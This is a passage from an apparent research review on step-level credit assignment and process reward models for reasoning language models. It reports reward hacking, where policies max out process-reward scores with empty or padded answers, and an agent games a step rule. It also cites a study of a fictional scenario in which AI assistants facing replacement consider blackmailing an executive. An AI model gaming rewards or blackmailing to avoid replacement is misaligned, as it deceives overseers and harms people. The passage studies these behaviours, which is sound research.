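Rewarding answers can also make valid steps less common, though it doesn't always. Valmeekam and colleagues trained some of their maze models further with GRPO. One model had first been trained on correct traces of mazes with randomly placed walls. Its accuracy on mazes of that type rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its right answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For a model trained on another type of maze, this share stayed at about 98% on mazes of that type.

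## Removing and resampling steps: the thought anchors experiments

Training on altered traces shows what a model can learn from, but not which steps of a finished trace its answer depended on. Correlation between a step and the answer is a poor guide to this. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025), a small model decided whether to interview job applicants. When its reasoning included the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was "no" 99% of the time, yet the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. To measure whether a step is necessary, researchers have to remove or replace it, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes.

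In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used three methods to look for "thought anchors", sentences that steer the rest of a trace. They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized reasoning model, on ten MATH problems that it solves 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The 20 traces average 144 sentences. A language model sorted the sentences into eight categories, including calculation, recalled facts, planning, self-checking, and "uncertainty management", which covers doubt and backtracking.

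### Replacing a sentence and starting again

Earlier studies often measured importance by cutting a trace off and forcing the model to answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at every sentence and compared the answers from before and after that sentence. Calculations changed the forced answers most. But this test undervalues plans, because the model has no chance to carry them out before it answers.

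Their resampling method lets the model carry on. For a sentence Sᵢ, it works as follows:

1. Give the model the trace up to just before Sᵢ and sample 100 completions. Each begins with a replacement sentence Tᵢ.
2. Keep the completions in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ. A separate model turns sentences into lists of numbers, and two sentences count as different if their similarity is below 0.8.
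3. Give the model the trace with Sᵢ included and sample 100 more completions.
4. Compare the two sets of final answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

importance(Sᵢ) = D( p ‖ q ) = Σₐ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

Here p(a) is the share of completions with answer a when the replacement differs from Sᵢ, and q(a) is the share when Sᵢ stays in place.

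The filter in stage 2 matters because a model often writes nearly the same sentence again. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and the model is right 80% of the time after Sᵢ. Of 100 replacements, 90 repeat the idea and also lead to 80% accuracy, while ten differ and lead to 20%. The filter keeps only the ten that differ, so the comparison is between 20% and 80%, and the divergence is 0.83. Without the filter, all 100 replacements count, their average accuracy is 74%, and the divergence from 80% is only 0.01. This unfiltered comparison resembles a step's advantage, which also averages over whatever the model might have written.

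The filtered estimate in this example uses only ten completions, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than ten are unreliable. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. They set it at the median similarity between original and replacement sentences, so half of the replacements automatically count as different.

Sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty had the highest importance by this measure, ahead of calculations and recalled facts. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern. Plans probably matter more because they often determine the calculations that follow. When the researchers resampled a calculation, the model tended to write a similar one, whereas plans and expressions of uncertainty varied more.

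This measure of importance doesn't distinguish sentences that help from sentences that hurt. A sentence that raises accuracy from 20% to 80% scores 0.83, and so does one that lowers it from 80% to 20%. A high score marks a place where the trace could have gone differently, so a designer who used the score as a reward would also need to know whether the sentence raised or lowered accuracy.

### Following the model's attention

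The second method measures attention inside the model. When a language model writes a token, components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight and draw information from it accordingly. For every head, Bogdan and colleagues calculated how much weight each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a few sentences. These heads gave the most weight to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, and little to calculations.

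The 16 most concentrated heads tended to attend to the same sentences, with a mean correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. Randomly chosen heads were also fairly well correlated, at 0.45. A sentence's position in the trace also affects these scores, which makes comparisons between categories less certain.

Attention weights do not prove influence, so the researchers switched heads off. On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64.1% of the time. Switching off 512 of its 1,920 heads lowered accuracy to 27.7% when they chose the receiver heads, whose attention is most concentrated, and to 37.3% when they chose other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, the gap was four points and could easily be chance. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than others, but this experiment doesn't show that the sentences they focus on matter more.

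The third method, attention suppression, blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change for the tokens of each later sentence. This is meant to isolate direct effects, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between. However, the model was not trained with attention blocked this way, so some of the measured change may come from the unfamiliar gap rather than from the loss of the sentence's content.

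To compare the methods, Bogdan and colleagues also used resampling to measure how much one sentence changes the chance that a later one appears. One problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

Across the 20 traces, the mean correlation between suppression and resampling was 0.20, and it was positive in 19 of them. For sentences fewer than five places apart, where most effects should be direct, it rose to 0.34. Receiver-head scores had a correlation of 0.22 with a sentence's overall effect on later sentences. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between suppression and resampling substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the two methods capture different kinds of influence. The agreement is evidence that the methods partly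 measure the same thing, but with correlations this low, the choice of method would often change which steps a reward credits. Self-checking, for example, received a lot of attention from receiver heads but had low importance when resampled.

### The base-16 problem

One trace shows how the methods work together. The model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first gets 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19.

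From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the resampled completions become steadily less accurate. In sentence 13 the model starts converting the number to decimal instead, and accuracy rises sharply. Forcing an immediate answer misses this turning point, because the conversion has not yet produced anything. The model goes on to find that the number is 419,430 in decimal, and calculates

⌊log₂ 419,430⌋ + 1 = 19

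where the brackets mean rounding down. It notices the conflict with its earlier answer of 20 and rechecks both parts of the conversion. In sentence 66 it explains that leading zeros don't count. Attention suppression links this explanation to sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck the figure of 20.

A reward for counterfactual importance would favour sentence 13. It would probably score the arithmetic in sentences 20 to 33 much lower, because the model would usually do similar arithmetic once it had chosen the conversion. The answer still depends on that arithmetic being right. Resampling measures a step's importance relative to what this model would otherwise have written, so it undervalues work the model does reliably.

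### When a removed idea comes back

A model can restate the content of a replaced sentence later in the trace. If "convert to decimal first" is replaced, the model may write it two sentences later and reach the same answer. The original sentence then looks unimportant even if the idea was essential.

Macar and colleagues measure this persistence with a resilience score. They remove a sentence, resample from that position, and find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning. If it is close enough, they remove it too and resample from its position. The score is the number of rounds before the idea stops returning. They then recalculate importance using only completions in which the idea never reappears.

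They applied this to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant faces replacement and could blackmail an executive to prevent it. With the ordinary importance measure, all kinds of sentences appeared about equally influential. With the stricter measure, planning sentences appeared more influential than the others. Statements about the assistant's own survival had almost no effect on the decision, with divergences of 0.001 to 0.003, although a reader might easily have taken them for the model's reason. These statements disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling.

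However, the stricter measure introduces a selection problem because it keeps completions according to what happens after the intervention, and the ones it keeps may be unusual in other ways. For example, short completions will be overrepresented because they have fewer chances to repeat an idea. If they are more or less accurate than long ones, some of the measured effect will come from length.

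### Edits by hand and sentences the model might write

In many experiments, researchers insert text they wrote themselves. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences the model could plausibly have produced at that point. To get these, they sampled many continuations and kept those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or a pause to reconsider. They also tried sentences from other models and from the same model's other traces.

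In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed decisions much more than the other three kinds, whose effects clustered near zero. For some kinds of sentence, resampling eliminated blackmail. Another analysis covered the text immediately after each insertion, both in this scenario and on MATH problems. The table shows how often the model ignored the inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan.

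| Inserted sentence | Blackmail, ignored | Blackmail, plan changed | MATH, ignored | MATH, plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| From the same model's other traces | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In mathematics, the model ignored handwritten sentences least often and resampled sentences most often, the opposite of what the blackmail results would suggest. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Their warning about artificial edits therefore applies less strongly to the mathematical experiments that provide most of the evidence on step rewards.

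The content of the sentences may also explain part of the difference in the blackmail scenario. "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would fit almost anywhere, while one of the resampled sentences, "However, that's speculative", responds to the plan just before it. A specific objection might change a decision more than a vague one, regardless of who wrote it.

### Which few steps are enough?

Even when a removed idea doesn't reappear, the rest of the trace may make up for its removal. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) intervened on single steps in traces from five reasoning models. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced the model's internal activations for it with an average from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected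 whether the model could reach the right answer, which the researchers attribute to redundancy.

Suppose a trace solves u² − 13u + 36 = 0 with the quadratic formula and then confirms the roots by factorising. Deleting either calculation leaves the roots in the trace, so each has a necessity close to zero, but deleting both removes the roots. Adding up the effects of single deletions would suggest that neither calculation mattered.

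Deleting a single sentence can also fail to reveal an influence that is spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from longer and longer openings of these traces. The model became more likely to give the hinted answer as the opening grew, usually gradually. The hint had influenced many small choices, and no single sentence accounted for most of its effect.

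Nikankin and colleagues therefore ask which small set of steps is enough to reach the answer. They give the model only the chosen steps, prompt it for an answer five times, and define

Sufficiency = (number of right answers) / 5

Sufficiency alone has an obvious flaw, because the single sentence "The answer is 45" would be enough for a problem whose answer is 45. The researchers delete such shortcuts first. They also require the remaining text to be something the model might plausibly write, which they measure with perplexity (how surprising the model finds a text):

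Attainability = 1 − (P(steps) − P(whole trace)) / (P(answer alone) − P(whole trace))

P is the perplexity given the problem. The score is 1 if the chosen steps are as predictable as the whole trace, and 0 if they are as surprising as the right answer with no working. Both scores must be at least 0.8.

The researchers used only traces that reached the right answer on problems the model couldn't reliably solve without reasoning. They truncated each trace as soon as it contained enough to answer, then removed steps one at a time, keeping each removal only if both scores stayed high enough. When they started with the steps that had the least measured influence on later text, 18% to 31% of the truncated trace remained, depending on the model and dataset.

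Removing steps in random order worked almost as well and left 22% to 33%. For one model on one dataset, random order even gave the smaller set. The final set therefore seems to depend on the removal order, and a trace may contain several small sets that are each enough. A reward that scored only the steps in one of them would be partly arbitrary.

A set of steps that is enough to state the answer may also leave out steps that helped the model find it. In the five-step trace about x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0, the substitution and the corrected roots would probably be enough. But a model may find the right method only after trying a wrong one, and this test would delete the wrong attempt. Because the model must answer immediately, the test may also undervalue plans, as forced answering did for Bogdan and colleagues. Nikankin and colleagues tried to sort the essential steps by function and found no clear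 pattern, whereas planning was prominent in the resampling experiments.

### Necessity as a reward

Resampling takes too much compute to use routinely in training. With 100 completions for each of 144 sentences, a trace needs about 14,400 completions, whereas DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question to train R1-Zero.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, tested a much cheaper version. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects. Each step of its reasoning contains a sub-question, an answer to it, and a time span and box showing where the evidence is. A frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning scores a step by deletion:

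Δᵢ = p(right answer | whole trace) − p(right answer | trace without step i)

The deletion also removes steps linked to step i by dependencies. The necessity reward for a trace is then

R = (share of steps with Δᵢ > 0.1) − 0.5 × (share of steps with Δᵢ ≤ 0.02)

Suppose the four steps of a trace have Δ values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0. The reward is 0.50 − 0.125 = 0.375. Removing the last step would raise it to 0.67 if the other values stayed the same. This is sensible if the last step is filler, but a check that confirms a right answer can also have a Δ of 0. The problem is worse when two calculations support each other, because each makes the other unnecessary and the reward penalises both. The policy could get a higher reward by writing only one of them, but it would lose the protection against mistakes.

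The policy also writes the dependency links, so it could in principle raise a step's measured necessity by linking other steps to it, so that deleting it removes more of the trace. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy don't report this happening.

They combined the necessity reward with two other step rewards, one for placing boxes correctly and one for matching a reference trace in content and order. The table compares these with rewards for the answer and format alone. Box overlap is the area shared by the model's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover.

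| Reward | Training runs | Accuracy | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 3 | 87.0% | 0.660 |
| Answer, format and all three step rewards | 2 | 86.7% | 0.667 |
| The same without necessity | 1 | 86.6% | 0.637 |

The step rewards did not improve accuracy. They seemed to improve box overlap when the researchers compared two runs with the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Overlap was 0.017 higher with the step rewards (95% interval 0.013 to 0.021), which looks conclusive.

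But the researchers also repeated the answer-and-format training with a second seed. This run beat the first by 0.015, with an interval of 0.010 to 0.019, although the reward was identical. The intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for randomness in training. With only one run per reward, the study would have appeared to show a clear gain from step rewards. Many published gains from step rewards are only one or two percentage points, so they need the same check.

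Leaving out the necessity term lowered overlap by 0.030, twice the difference between the two seeds. This might mean the term helps, but it comes from one run. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy found no consistent effect, and they say two or three seeds and 1,000 training steps are too few to rule out a small one.

Their main experiment shows that evidence in a video can be as redundant as steps in a trace. They blacked out the boxes a model had cited and compared this with blacking out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames. On CLEVRER, this changed 9.7% of right answers to wrong ones, against 4.5% for the other boxes. On NExT-QA, a set of real videos, the figures were nearly equal, at 2.3% and 2.1%. Each citation there covered only about two of the 16 frames the model saw, while the person or object was typically visible in 14. Blacking out the person or object everywhere it appeared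 changed 10.2% of right answers, against 5.5% for the comparison boxes.

### Rewarding steps that the source supports

A step reward with a different target has better results. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), Nie, Deng and colleagues call a step faithful if the text supplied with the question supports it. This is a form of validity, unrelated to whether the answer depended on the step.

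FaithRL trains small models to answer questions about a passage. If the answer is wrong, every part of the trace gets −1. If it is right, a detector gives each sentence +1 when the passage supports it and −1 when it doesn't. Training also cuts a trace off at its first unsupported sentence and has the model write a new continuation from there. The original and new traces share an opening, so the difference between their rewards applies to the parts where they differ. This resembles the resampling in *Thought Anchors*, except that the detector determines where resampling starts.

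Nie and colleagues report that FaithRL improved on the best competing method by an average of 7.29% in answer accuracy and 1.73% in the share of answers the passage supports. These appear to be relative gains. In percentage points, accuracy rose by 8.1 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 3.8 for the one with 1.7 billion and 1.2 for the one with 0.6 billion. The share of supported answers rose by 2.5, 0.2 and 1.3 points, respectively. FaithRL's average standard deviations over five runs were between 0.4 and 1.2 points, so the two larger accuracy gains are convincing but the 0.2-point gain in supported answers is not.

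The sentence scores may not account for most of the improvement. Without resampling, only 67.2% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers had support in the passage, barely above the untrained model's 66.2% and well below the 77.3% with answer rewards alone. Accuracy without resampling was 54.3%, compared with 62.3% for the full method and 38.7% for answer rewards alone. The component tests don't include resampling without sentence scores, so they can't fully separate the two contributions.

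The sentence scores also led to reward hacking, as the models wrote supported statements that added nothing. Nie and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for a supported sentence that closely resembles an earlier one. The reduction is 0.2 for the first repetition and grows with each further one. This discourages restatement, but an irrelevant fact copied from the passage still earns full credit if it is new to the trace.

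They also show why an unsupported step can matter even when the answer is right. They collected traces that had right answers but contained unsupported statements, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on those statements. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of the new questions. This figure is inflated because they generated five questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors. Still, the false statements evidently reflected misreadings that could affect other answers. A necessity reward would score such a statement the same as a correct but redundant check, because deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged.

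## Can a judge tell from the text which steps mattered?

One model's long solution to a competition geometry problem includes two self-checks. The first, at step 220, raises a possible error in "the problem setup", and the second, at step 305, raises one in "the coordinate assignment for point A". Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second uncovered a sign error in the position of one point and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

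The second remark is more specific, but that is not a reliable clue, because a model's specific suspicions can also turn out to be wrong. Sampling rollouts shows which steps mattered, but it takes a lot of compute. Step rewards would need much less if a judge could find the important steps by reading, and Du and colleagues tested whether language models can do this.

### Finding the steps that changed the outcome

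The researchers took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to three years of AIME. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote ten solutions to each problem, mostly with their extended "thinking" mode off. The researchers then sampled 50 rollouts at every step.

Their main measure is the share of rollouts that end in the same answer as the original trace, whether that answer is right or wrong. They call the change in this share at a step its self-advantage. They chose this measure to explain what the model did. If a trace ends in a wrong answer, the chance of a right answer may be close to zero throughout, so tracking that chance wouldn't show where the wrong answer came from. For traces with right answers, self-advantage is the same as ordinary advantage.

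A step is consequential if it changes the share by more than 0.1 in either direction. Fifty rollouts at each step are too few to detect a change that small by comparing neighbouring steps. When the share is near 0.5, they reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more, and detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at each step.

Du and colleagues therefore used changepoint detection, which assumes the share stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. The method searches for the division into level stretches that best fits the data, with a penalty for each extra jump. A stretch of 25 steps pools 1,250 rollouts, which is enough to detect much smaller changes. The researchers kept a jump only if it had at least a 95% probability of exceeding 0.1 and they could locate it at a single step from the data.

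The resulting labels are stable. When the researchers selected steps using half of the rollouts, 97–99% of those steps passed the same test on the other half. Only 10–36% did when the researchers compared neighbouring steps instead. In simulations, however, the method missed about a quarter of jumps of 0.2, and it often attributed a gradual climb to one step.

### Most steps change little

About 2% of the steps in the smallest model's solutions were consequential. With thinking mode on, the figure was about 0.5%. Solutions to the hard AIME problems almost always had at least one consequential step, while many solutions to easier problems had none.

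In traces with right answers, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were most often consequential when thinking mode was off, and calculations and expressions of uncertainty were when it was on. In traces with wrong answers, the step that stated the final answer was most often consequential, which suggests that these models often produce a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it. These results don't justify rewarding every expression of doubt, because that would also reward step 220.

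The researchers also tracked how the chance of a right answer changed over each trace, counting it as high when at least 32 of 50 rollouts succeeded. With thinking mode on, the share of the smallest model's traces where the chance stayed high throughout rose from 24% to 61%. Without thinking mode, the share rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. Stronger performance therefore came mostly from traces that were likely to succeed from the first step, and much less from recoveries.

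Du and colleagues go too far in concluding that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. Each rollout includes all the reasoning the model writes after the rollout starts. A high chance of success at the first step shows that the model will probably reach the right answer, but it may still need that reasoning to do so.

A hint in the prompt can make the reasoning matter less. The researchers gave the smallest model 100 accounts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses had a consequential step, but only 15% did when the prompt included an expert's opinion that the writer was not in the wrong.

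### Required steps with no advantage

A step can be logically required and still have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a Boolean expression. Suppose a model always evaluates "(true and false) or (not false)" correctly. The step "not false is true" is required, because the answer would be wrong if the model had written "not false is false". But the chance of success is 1 both before and after the step.

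The relation between advantage and necessity can be written exactly. Let π be the probability that the model writes this step, Q the chance of success after it, and Q′ the average chance of success after the other steps it might have written. The value before the step is

V = πQ + (1 − π)Q′

and the advantage is therefore

A = Q − V = (1 − π)(Q − Q′)

The difference Q − Q′ is one way to define the step's necessity, and it is close to what the thought anchors experiments estimate. The step's advantage is this difference multiplied by the probability that the model would have written something else. The numbers in the table are invented.

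| Step | π | Q | Q′ | Necessity | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine but required | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Rare insight | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Filler | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The routine step is the most necessary of the three but has almost no advantage. This is acceptable for training because the model already writes the step 99% of the time, and when it writes something else, the alternative has an advantage of −0.99 and training discourages it. But advantage is a poor guide to which steps the answer depends on.

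Du and colleagues didn't measure necessity, because it is hard to decide when another step is different enough to count as an alternative.

### How well judges found consequential steps

The judges were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. For each step, a judge received the problem, the known answer, the full solution and the step, and estimated the step's self-advantage in a single call. The researchers also trained critics by fine-tuning the same models on the rollout results.

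To score the judges, the researchers ranked the steps by predicted importance and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are consequential, and a judge's top 50 include 10 of them. Precision, the share of selected steps that are consequential, is 10 of 50, or 20%. Recall, the share of consequential steps that are selected, is 10 of 20, or 50%. The area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. In this example, a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential.

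No judge could be expected to score 1, because the labels are noisy estimates from a limited number of rollouts. To estimate a realistic maximum, the researchers ranked steps using half of the rollouts and scored that ranking against labels from the other half. This gave a noise ceiling of about 0.6.

The best untrained judge scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. The trained critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on wrong-answer traces, about half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on right-answer traces, or 10–20% of the ceiling. Larger critics did little better than small ones.

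Part of the gap between right and wrong answers may arise because the consequential step in a wrong-answer trace is often the one that states the answer, which a critic can recognise without following the mathematics. Du and colleagues also suggest that obvious mistakes are easier to spot than the steps that make a solution work.

The results differ when the target is the chance of a right answer, which most step rewards are meant to raise. On this target the critics scored 0.028 to 0.092 overall, against a ceiling of 0.60. Relative to chance, they did at least as well on right-answer traces as on wrong-answer ones. The critics' success on wrong-answer traces therefore seems to depend on predicting where the model settled on its own answer.

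Nikankin and colleagues found a similar weakness using a measure closer to necessity. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger judge, whether each step could be removed without losing the right answer. Its judgments were correct at most 60% of the time, on a test where guessing would score 50%. Using its rankings to choose which steps to remove left larger sets of essential steps than removing steps in random order.

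However, classifiers trained on a model's internal activations reached at least 80% on the same test. They did equally well when the activations came from a different model that had only read the trace. So the text must contain much of the information, even though the prompted judge didn't extract it. This result is compatible with the critics' poor performance because the two tests differ in difficulty. If only 2% of steps mattered, a classifier that was right 80% of the time on both kinds of step would have a precision of 7.5%.

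Du and colleagues' results may not apply to stronger models. The models that wrote the solutions had at most 8 billion parameters, and the judges were small by current standards. Scores rose with the judge's size, from 0.021 for the smallest to 0.065 for the best. A judge might do better if it were called several times per step or compared each step with alternatives. The judging experiments also covered only mathematics.

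### Rewarding steps on a judge's word

Despite these results, training on judged steps can work very well. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to act as an agent in two simulated settings. In ALFWorld, it uses text commands to do household tasks, such as putting a hot cup in a cabinet. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that matches a description.

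Their method, DM-PRM, uses a decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with a probability and writes no text. The researchers used a commercial one without training it on either task. For each step, they asked whether the step had made progress towards completing the task. If pₖ is the probability of "yes" for step k, the step's credit is

cₖ = (pₖ − average p) / max(standard deviation of p, 0.1)

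The average and standard deviation cover all steps in the eight attempts at the same task. Training adds this credit, multiplied by a weight, to the usual GRPO advantage.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | 66.3% | 90.0% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| WebShop | 59.1% | 72.2% |

The ALFWorld results are averages of three training runs for each method, and DM-PRM did better in all three. The WebShop result is less certain because most of its test goals also appear in training. On goals the agent had not trained on, success rose from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run per method.

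The researchers also tested a simple rule that gave credit to any valid step that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier one. After 60 iterations on ALFWorld, the agent trained with this rule succeeded in 11.4% of seen rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. It had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. Each result comes from a single run, but the differences are large enough to show that the content of the judgments mattered.

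### Why weak judgments can still help

Du and colleagues wanted to find the rare steps that changed the outcome by more than 0.1, while Fan and colleagues only needed to separate useful steps from useless ones. The second task is much easier in ALFWorld because the environment responds to every action, often with "Nothing happens" when the action fails. In the first training iteration, 38% of steps were invalid or had no effect. The decision model gave these steps an average score of 0.06, compared with 0.48 for going to a new place. Fan and colleagues didn't measure the steps' advantages with rollouts, so it's unclear whether the decision model could tell which ones were consequential.

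The decision model was also given the outcome of each episode. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) similarly found that step credit from a decision model was most useful when the model was given the rest of the episode. But hindsight can't explain the contrast between the studies, because Du and colleagues' judges were given the whole solution too.

Random errors in the judgments also average out over training, as they do with noisy rollout estimates. The first ALFWorld iteration had 5,819 steps. If a judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with the steps' true advantages, that correlation would be more than seven standard errors above zero, assuming the steps were independent. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studied noisy rewards for final answers, and its results fit the prediction that noise mainly slows learning as long as the reward remains informative.

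Averaging doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction. Untrained WebShop agents usually bought the wrong product, so buying averaged a score of 0.08, while searching averaged 0.46. In a pilot run, the agent learned from this credit to avoid buying, and within three iterations purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes. The judgments may have been right about the individual purchases, but no agent can complete the task without buying something. Fan and colleagues solved the problem by comparing purchases only with other purchases, and searches only with other searches. As with process advantage verifiers, crediting each step only with its own score can change which policy is best.

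Some errors in a reward do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that errors in rewarding outputs the policy rarely writes have little effect. Giving a mediocre output too low a reward can even speed up learning, because the policy might otherwise get stuck on it. These results are for rewards on whole outputs, but they suggest why a judge's overall accuracy may poorly predict how well it works in training.

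In the first ALFWorld iteration, every attempt failed on nine of the 16 tasks. Step judgments still provide a learning signal in such cases, as does the credit for correct openings in *Save the Good Prefix*.

In mathematics, the same idea has so far brought a smaller benefit. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, had a decision model flag the first error in each of 800 failed solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. The policy then solved each problem again from just before the flagged step and from just after it. Including the flagged step cut the success rate from 13.3% to 6.9%, while including a random step made no real difference (9.1% and 9.7%), so the decision model had found steps that did harm.

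Using these judgments in training added little. On 1,758 hard problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor gave failed attempts partial credit based on how far they got before the first error. The resulting policy scored 75.7% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% when the reward used only the known answers, and the difference could easily be chance. The partial credit applied to the whole attempt, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of crediting individual steps.

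A judge can also propose steps for rollouts to test. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge selects a segment of an agent's episode, and the method then samples new continuations to measure the segment's advantage. A wrong choice wastes computation but doesn't give a useless segment a high reward. Du and colleagues' results suggest that using a judge this way would save the most computation on wrong-answer traces. On the benchmarks used to train the critics, 55–60% of the steps the critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential in wrong-answer traces, but only 8–16% were in right-answer traces.

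## What trained process reward models respond to

A PRM trained on step labels may learn the property that the labels describe, or it may learn features that usually accompany it, such as tidy algebra and a confident conclusion. Ordinary solutions are a poor test of which it learned, because these features tend to occur together. Auditors therefore edit solutions and compare the scores:

ΔR = (score after the edit) − (score before the edit)

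Rewording a step, padding the solution, reordering independent steps, or adding "clearly" should leave the score unchanged. Adding a false assumption or pairing the solution with the wrong question should lower it. In the five-step trace about x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0, writing "Clearly, let u = x²" should give a ΔR of zero. Changing the 13 in the question to 15 without changing the solution should give a large negative ΔR.

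### Rewording and logical faults

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested how eight kinds of edit to ProcessBench solutions changed the scores from two open PRMs, each with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote and checked the edits, and the researchers reviewed cases where the score moved by more than 0.5. For the Qwen team's PRM, which was trained to find errors, they used the lowest step score. For a Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success, they used the last score. The table gives the average change in score.

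| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Wording had almost no effect on either PRM's scores, but the two PRMs missed different logical faults. Unfounded assumptions barely lowered the Skywork PRM's scores. They usually lowered the Qwen PRM's scores heavily, though many solutions with such assumptions kept nearly their full score. The Qwen PRM's scores hardly changed when the question was missing, which suggests that it mainly scores whether the steps fit together.

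The results for swapped questions are inconsistent. The paper's text describes the Skywork PRM as reliable on this test, with a typical change of about −0.8, and the Qwen PRM as largely insensitive to the swap, but the averages suggest the opposite. The Skywork changes have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of them could have been −0.8 or lower.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That is too strong for the Qwen PRM, whose score fell by 0.85 when only the numbers in the question changed. The Skywork result for assumptions may also reflect a PRM that estimates success rather than validity. In the paper's example, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are both greater than 20, and the calculation then continues as before. This should lower a validity score, but it need not lower an estimate of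 success if the answer is unaffected.

### Training on the score alone

Unlike an edit, training against a PRM tests it on text optimised to score highly. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With a small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

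AIME is very hard for a model of this size, so its accuracy had little room to fall. A run with answer rewards would have shown how much it could improve. Still, the experiment shows that both scores can rise almost to their maximum without any improvement in the answers.

The two policies raised their scores in different ways. The one trained on the Skywork PRM wrote elaborate, fluent but flawed solutions. The one trained on the Qwen PRM replied to every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Like the "Thank you" replies from PURE's policy, this sentence contains no mistakes for the PRM to detect.

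To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
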